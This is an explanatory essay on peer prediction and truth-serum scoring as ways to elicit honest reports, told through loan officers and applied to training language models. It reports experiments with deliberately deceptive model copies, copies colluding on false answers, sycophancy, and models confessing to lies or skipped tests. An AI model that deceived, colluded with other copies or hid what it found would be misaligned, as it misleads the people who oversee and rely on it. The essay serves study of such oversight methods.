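| Answer | Share who gave it | Average predicted share | Score for the answer | Score for the prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30% | 7.6% | +1.38 | −0.03 | +1.35 |
| 3 | 70% | 90.2% | −0.25 | −0.32 | −0.58 |

The average predictions are geometric means, so they don't add up to exactly 100 percent. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. A prediction scores zero if it is perfect and negative otherwise. A majority vote would have chosen 3, but 4 scores higher under the truth serum.

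Prelec proved that answering and predicting honestly is an equilibrium in a large enough group whose members start from the same beliefs. The surprisingly common answer can still be wrong, because a mistake can also be more common than people expect.

### Two officers and a weak predictor

Language models can supply the probabilities that Miller and his co-authors needed to know in advance. The method of Qiu and colleagues uses a source, whose answer is being scored, a target, who answers the same question, and a third model that predicts the target's answer. They call the third model an expert, though it is often the weakest of the three, so "predictor" is a clearer name. The source's score is

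log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

where both probabilities come from the predictor. The participants take turns as source and target, and each participant's score is its average as a source. The predictor doesn't have to know which answer is right. In the experiments, it saw a few earlier questions with both participants' answers, then the source's answer to a new question. The researchers measured how probable it found the target's actual answer, then repeated the measurement without the source's answers.

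Suppose two loan officers independently judge the same borrowers. Each sees half of them as good and half as bad, and they agree 80 percent of the time. If their reports match, the first officer scores log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If they differ, she scores log(0.2/0.5), or −0.92. The table assumes the second officer is honest.

| What the first officer reports | How often the reports match | Average score |
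|---|---|---|
| What she saw | 80% | 0.19 |
| Always "good" | 50% | −0.22 |
| The opposite of what she saw | 20% | −0.64 |

A bank could use these scores to reduce an agency problem by paying loan officers for points. An officer who sees a bad borrower and reports "good" scores 0.83 points less on average than if she had reported honestly. If she earns a $500 commission on the loan, the bank has to pay a little over $600 a point to make honest reporting worth more to her than the commission.

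That calculation fails if the second officer is on commission too. If both always say "good", their reports match every time, and each earns 0.47 as well as the commission. A predictor that learns from their record would prevent this, because once it predicts "good" every time, a report of "good" doesn't improve its prediction and scores zero.

If both officers report the opposite of what they saw, they still agree 80 percent of the time and earn 0.19. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) scores models against each other with a different formula but has the same exception. A bank could catch this by checking a few reports against borrowers it already knows about.

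### What the theorems assume

Qiu and his co-authors prove two theorems. In the simpler one, all participants and predictors share the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score.

The theorem covers participants who disguise their own judgments, but not those who report something else instead. Suppose the two officers report whether the borrower wore a suit. Half of the borrowers do, and the officers agree about it 95 percent of the time. Each officer would score 0.49, compared with 0.19 for reporting their real judgments, though wearing a suit may be unrelated to repayment. The scores reward reporting anything that both officers can easily see, so somebody still has to make sure they are answering the intended question.

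People don't all share the same beliefs, and neither do models trained on different data. The other theorem covers this case if participants' and predictors' beliefs are random draws from the same population. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if the number of participants and the number of predictors are each at least

(16(*I* + *L*)/ε) × log((*I* + *L*)/ε + *A*/δ)

Here *I* limits how much one answer can reveal about another, *L* limits how far people's beliefs can differ, and *A* is the number of possible answers. ε is the most anyone can expect to gain by lying, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

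Suppose *I* and *L* are both 1, so neither a colleague's answer nor a change of person alters any probability by more than a factor of about 2.7. With an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 5 percent, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 predictors for a question with four options. For free-text answers of up to about a thousand characters, the number is around 1.5 million. An ε of 0.1 is still about half of what the honest officer earns.

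These numbers are sufficient, and far smaller groups may also work. But the main training experiment had four participants and one predictor, so this theorem can't explain its success.

### What happened in the experiments

The four participants were copies of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and one copy had instructions to deceive. The predictor, SmolLM-135M, had 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many. The researchers used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects and kept the right answers out of the scoring and training.

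They first trained the Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer whichever had the higher peer prediction score, and it recovered most of the accuracy it had lost. For comparison, they trained it on ratings from a model judge, which read each answer and rated its quality. Peer prediction with the tiny predictor worked better than a judge of the same size and better than one with 7 billion parameters.

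The difference was largest when a weak model had to assess a strong one. Judges did worse than random guessing at identifying deceivers 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceiver was more than 100 times larger. Peer prediction also worked on a model that had not been instructed to deceive but had learned to mislead people from ordinary training on human feedback.

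The paper explains this by comparing the predictor to a juror. A capable juror can work out the target's answer alone, so an informant adds little. A weak juror depends on the informant, so an honest one helps a lot and a dishonest one does a lot of damage, which makes the two easier to tell apart.

The detailed results are less consistent. The table shows how often an honest copy of a model outscored a deceptive copy of the same model. Guessing would give 50 percent.

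| Predictor | Qwen 7B participants | Qwen 3B participants | Qwen 1.5B participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 0.36B | 78.5% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 76.9% | 75.0% | 73.2% |
| Qwen 3B | 44.3% | 54.2% | 62.4% |
| Qwen 7B | 74.1% | 74.6% | 80.6% |

The smallest predictor does well against larger models, as the explanation suggests. But the 7B predictor does best against the smallest participants, and the 3B predictor does worse than chance against the largest, so a developer can't choose a predictor by size alone. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several on questions with known answers, which is sensible but means that developers still need some known answers.

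Detecting deception is also easier than detecting mistakes. With a 0.5B predictor, the correlation between an answer's peer prediction score and its correctness was 0.19, compared with −0.02 for a judge of that size. With 7B models, the correlation was −0.16 for peer prediction and 0.24 for the judge. The researchers note that correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low even for a good score, but that doesn't explain a negative one. A developer with a capable judge it can trust should probably use the judge, which also needs less computing.

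Averaged by subject, the correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The researchers suspect that models' beliefs differ more outside science. If so, the method may do badly on reports about a borrower's character, because people's beliefs about it differ a great deal.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

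Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so comparing their answers is a poor way to find errors. If every copy answers that the small circle makes three turns, the comparison will not reveal that the answer is wrong.

Using models from different companies may not make their answers much more independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judgments were about as correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same company.

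Those studies tested voting and consensus, which peer prediction is supposed to improve on. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) also gives a more hopeful account, in which a panel of models works well if their errors are different enough that the models rarely agree on a wrong answer. Asking one model repeatedly doesn't achieve this because it tends to repeat its errors.

Qiu and his co-authors tested whether their method merely rewards answers for resembling the majority. Small predictors still did well when participants came from three model families and, in a separate test, when equal numbers were honest and deceptive. But in another test, with four copies of one model and a 7B predictor, deceptive copies scored higher than honest ones once they made up at least half of the group. With a 0.36B predictor, a copy that switched to deception on its own generally scored lower than if it had stayed honest,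 whatever the others did.

Copies of a model might also coordinate without communicating, since each can expect the others to reason as it does. To guard against collusion among people, Miller and colleagues suggest waiting until all the reports are in before choosing which to compare, and having an outside expert review suspicious patterns. Waiting makes it harder for two reviewers to strike a deal, but it doesn't stop copies from all giving the same false answer without one.

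Copies of one model are good enough for some purposes. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) tried to reduce sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. They asked one model the same true-or-false question many times while a user pressed it to give a particular answer. Each response included an answer and a prediction of how the other responses would split between true and false, and they used the truth serum to calculate the reward.

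After training, the model changed its answer under pressure 4 percent of the time, down from 23 percent, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80 to 93 percent. These results were about as good as those from training on the right answers, but the method took more computing than several that use those answers. The responses all come from the same model, so they share the same starting beliefs, as the truth serum requires. The researchers also prove that if the whole group agrees in advance on one answering rule, it can't score higher than it would by answering honestly.

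This works because the model often knows the right answer and only has to stop abandoning it. The truth serum can't supply knowledge the model lacks, and Mytsyk and colleagues say that it measures the model's own belief. The theory also explains only part of their result. Two versions of the truth serum designed for small groups didn't reduce sycophancy, while a simpler scheme that requires no predictions did. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the reduction comes from the extra reward for rare answers.

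### Knowledge that nobody else has

A lender most needs an officer's report when the officer knows something nobody else does, but peer prediction gives no credit for it. Suppose an officer phones a shop owner, who lets slip that the landlord is ending his lease. Nothing her colleague has seen would reveal this. Knowing about the lease therefore doesn't help predict the colleague's report, which has a 50 percent chance of being "good" either way. The officer's score is log(0.5/0.5), which is zero.

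The problem gets worse if she has to combine everything she knows into one rating. Suppose the owner's file made a good impression on her before the call, so there is an 80 percent chance that her colleague will report "good". She then expects to score −0.64 if she reports "bad" because of the lease, and 0.19 if she ignores the lease and reports "good".

In their slides, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a participant has no incentive to report information if she knows that nobody else has it. They suggest using a large and varied group, so that she can't be sure she is the only one who knows. They suggest the same remedy for collusion, and call both proposals "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

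In the lease example, the remedy works only if many of her colleagues also know about the lease. Suppose the bank compares her report with a randomly chosen colleague's, and colleagues who have heard about the lease report "bad". If the predictor keeps using the same probabilities, she does better to report "bad" only if more than three in eight of her colleagues have heard about the lease, in which case it is hardly local knowledge.

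Miller and colleagues describe a similar problem when a reviewer has separate information about what the next reviewer will think. An economist on a grant panel might know how computer scientists will see a proposal, and shade her report towards their view. Miller and colleagues recommend asking for each kind of judgment separately. The officer could then rate the file and the phone call on different lines, and would no longer lose points for mentioning the lease. But she still wouldn't gain any, so she would have little reason to make the call. Stein's officer in Little Rock stopped learning about local shops for much the same reason.

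If the agent is an AI, developers could give the transcript of the call to a second copy of the agent. The lease would then no longer be private, and a report of it could earn a positive score.

### Waiting for the outcome

If a bank can wait to see whether the borrower repays, it can score the officer's forecast directly with a proper scoring rule. Suppose she would estimate a 10 percent chance of default from the file alone, but 60 percent once she considers the lease. Under the logarithmic rule, her expected score is −0.67 if she reports 60 percent and −1.42 if she reports 10 percent.

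| How the bank scores her | She reports what the lease implies | She reports what the file implies |
|---|---|---|
| Against a colleague's rating | −0.64 | +0.19 |
| Against whether the borrower repays | −0.67 | −1.42 |

The two scores measure different things, so only comparisons within each row matter. Using what she alone knows lowers her score by 0.83 when she is scored against her colleague's rating, and raises it by 0.75 when she is scored against repayment. Scoring against repayment doesn't require anyone else to know about the lease or require her to prove it.

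So for lending, it is usually better to wait for the outcome, despite the delay. But an officer whose pessimistic forecast leads the bank to refuse a loan is in much the same position as Miller's committee member with a veto, unless the bank approves a few such borrowers at random.

Peer prediction is more useful for work whose outcome nobody will see, such as summaries of long documents. This is particularly true if several models can read the same material and the main worry is that one of them is hiding what it found.

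Another approach is to reward a model for admitting what it did wrong. According to a summary by arabello, *Training Large Language Models for Honesty Through Self-Reported Confessions* trained GPT-5-Thinking to write a confession after its main answer and rewarded the confession only for honesty. The model often confessed to lies or omissions. Since a confession can't lower the reward for the main answer, the training gives the model less incentive to hide a shortcut. Someone still has to judge whether the confession is honest. This is easier for a skipped test, which shows up in the record, than for a doubt about a borrower that the model never wrote down.

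Developers could test whether peer prediction discourages a model from reporting information that only it has. They could give several copies of a model the same loan file, add a page about the lease to one copy's file, and train all the copies on peer prediction scores. If the copy with the extra page gradually stops mentioning the lease, training on the scores is making it leave out information the other copies don't have.
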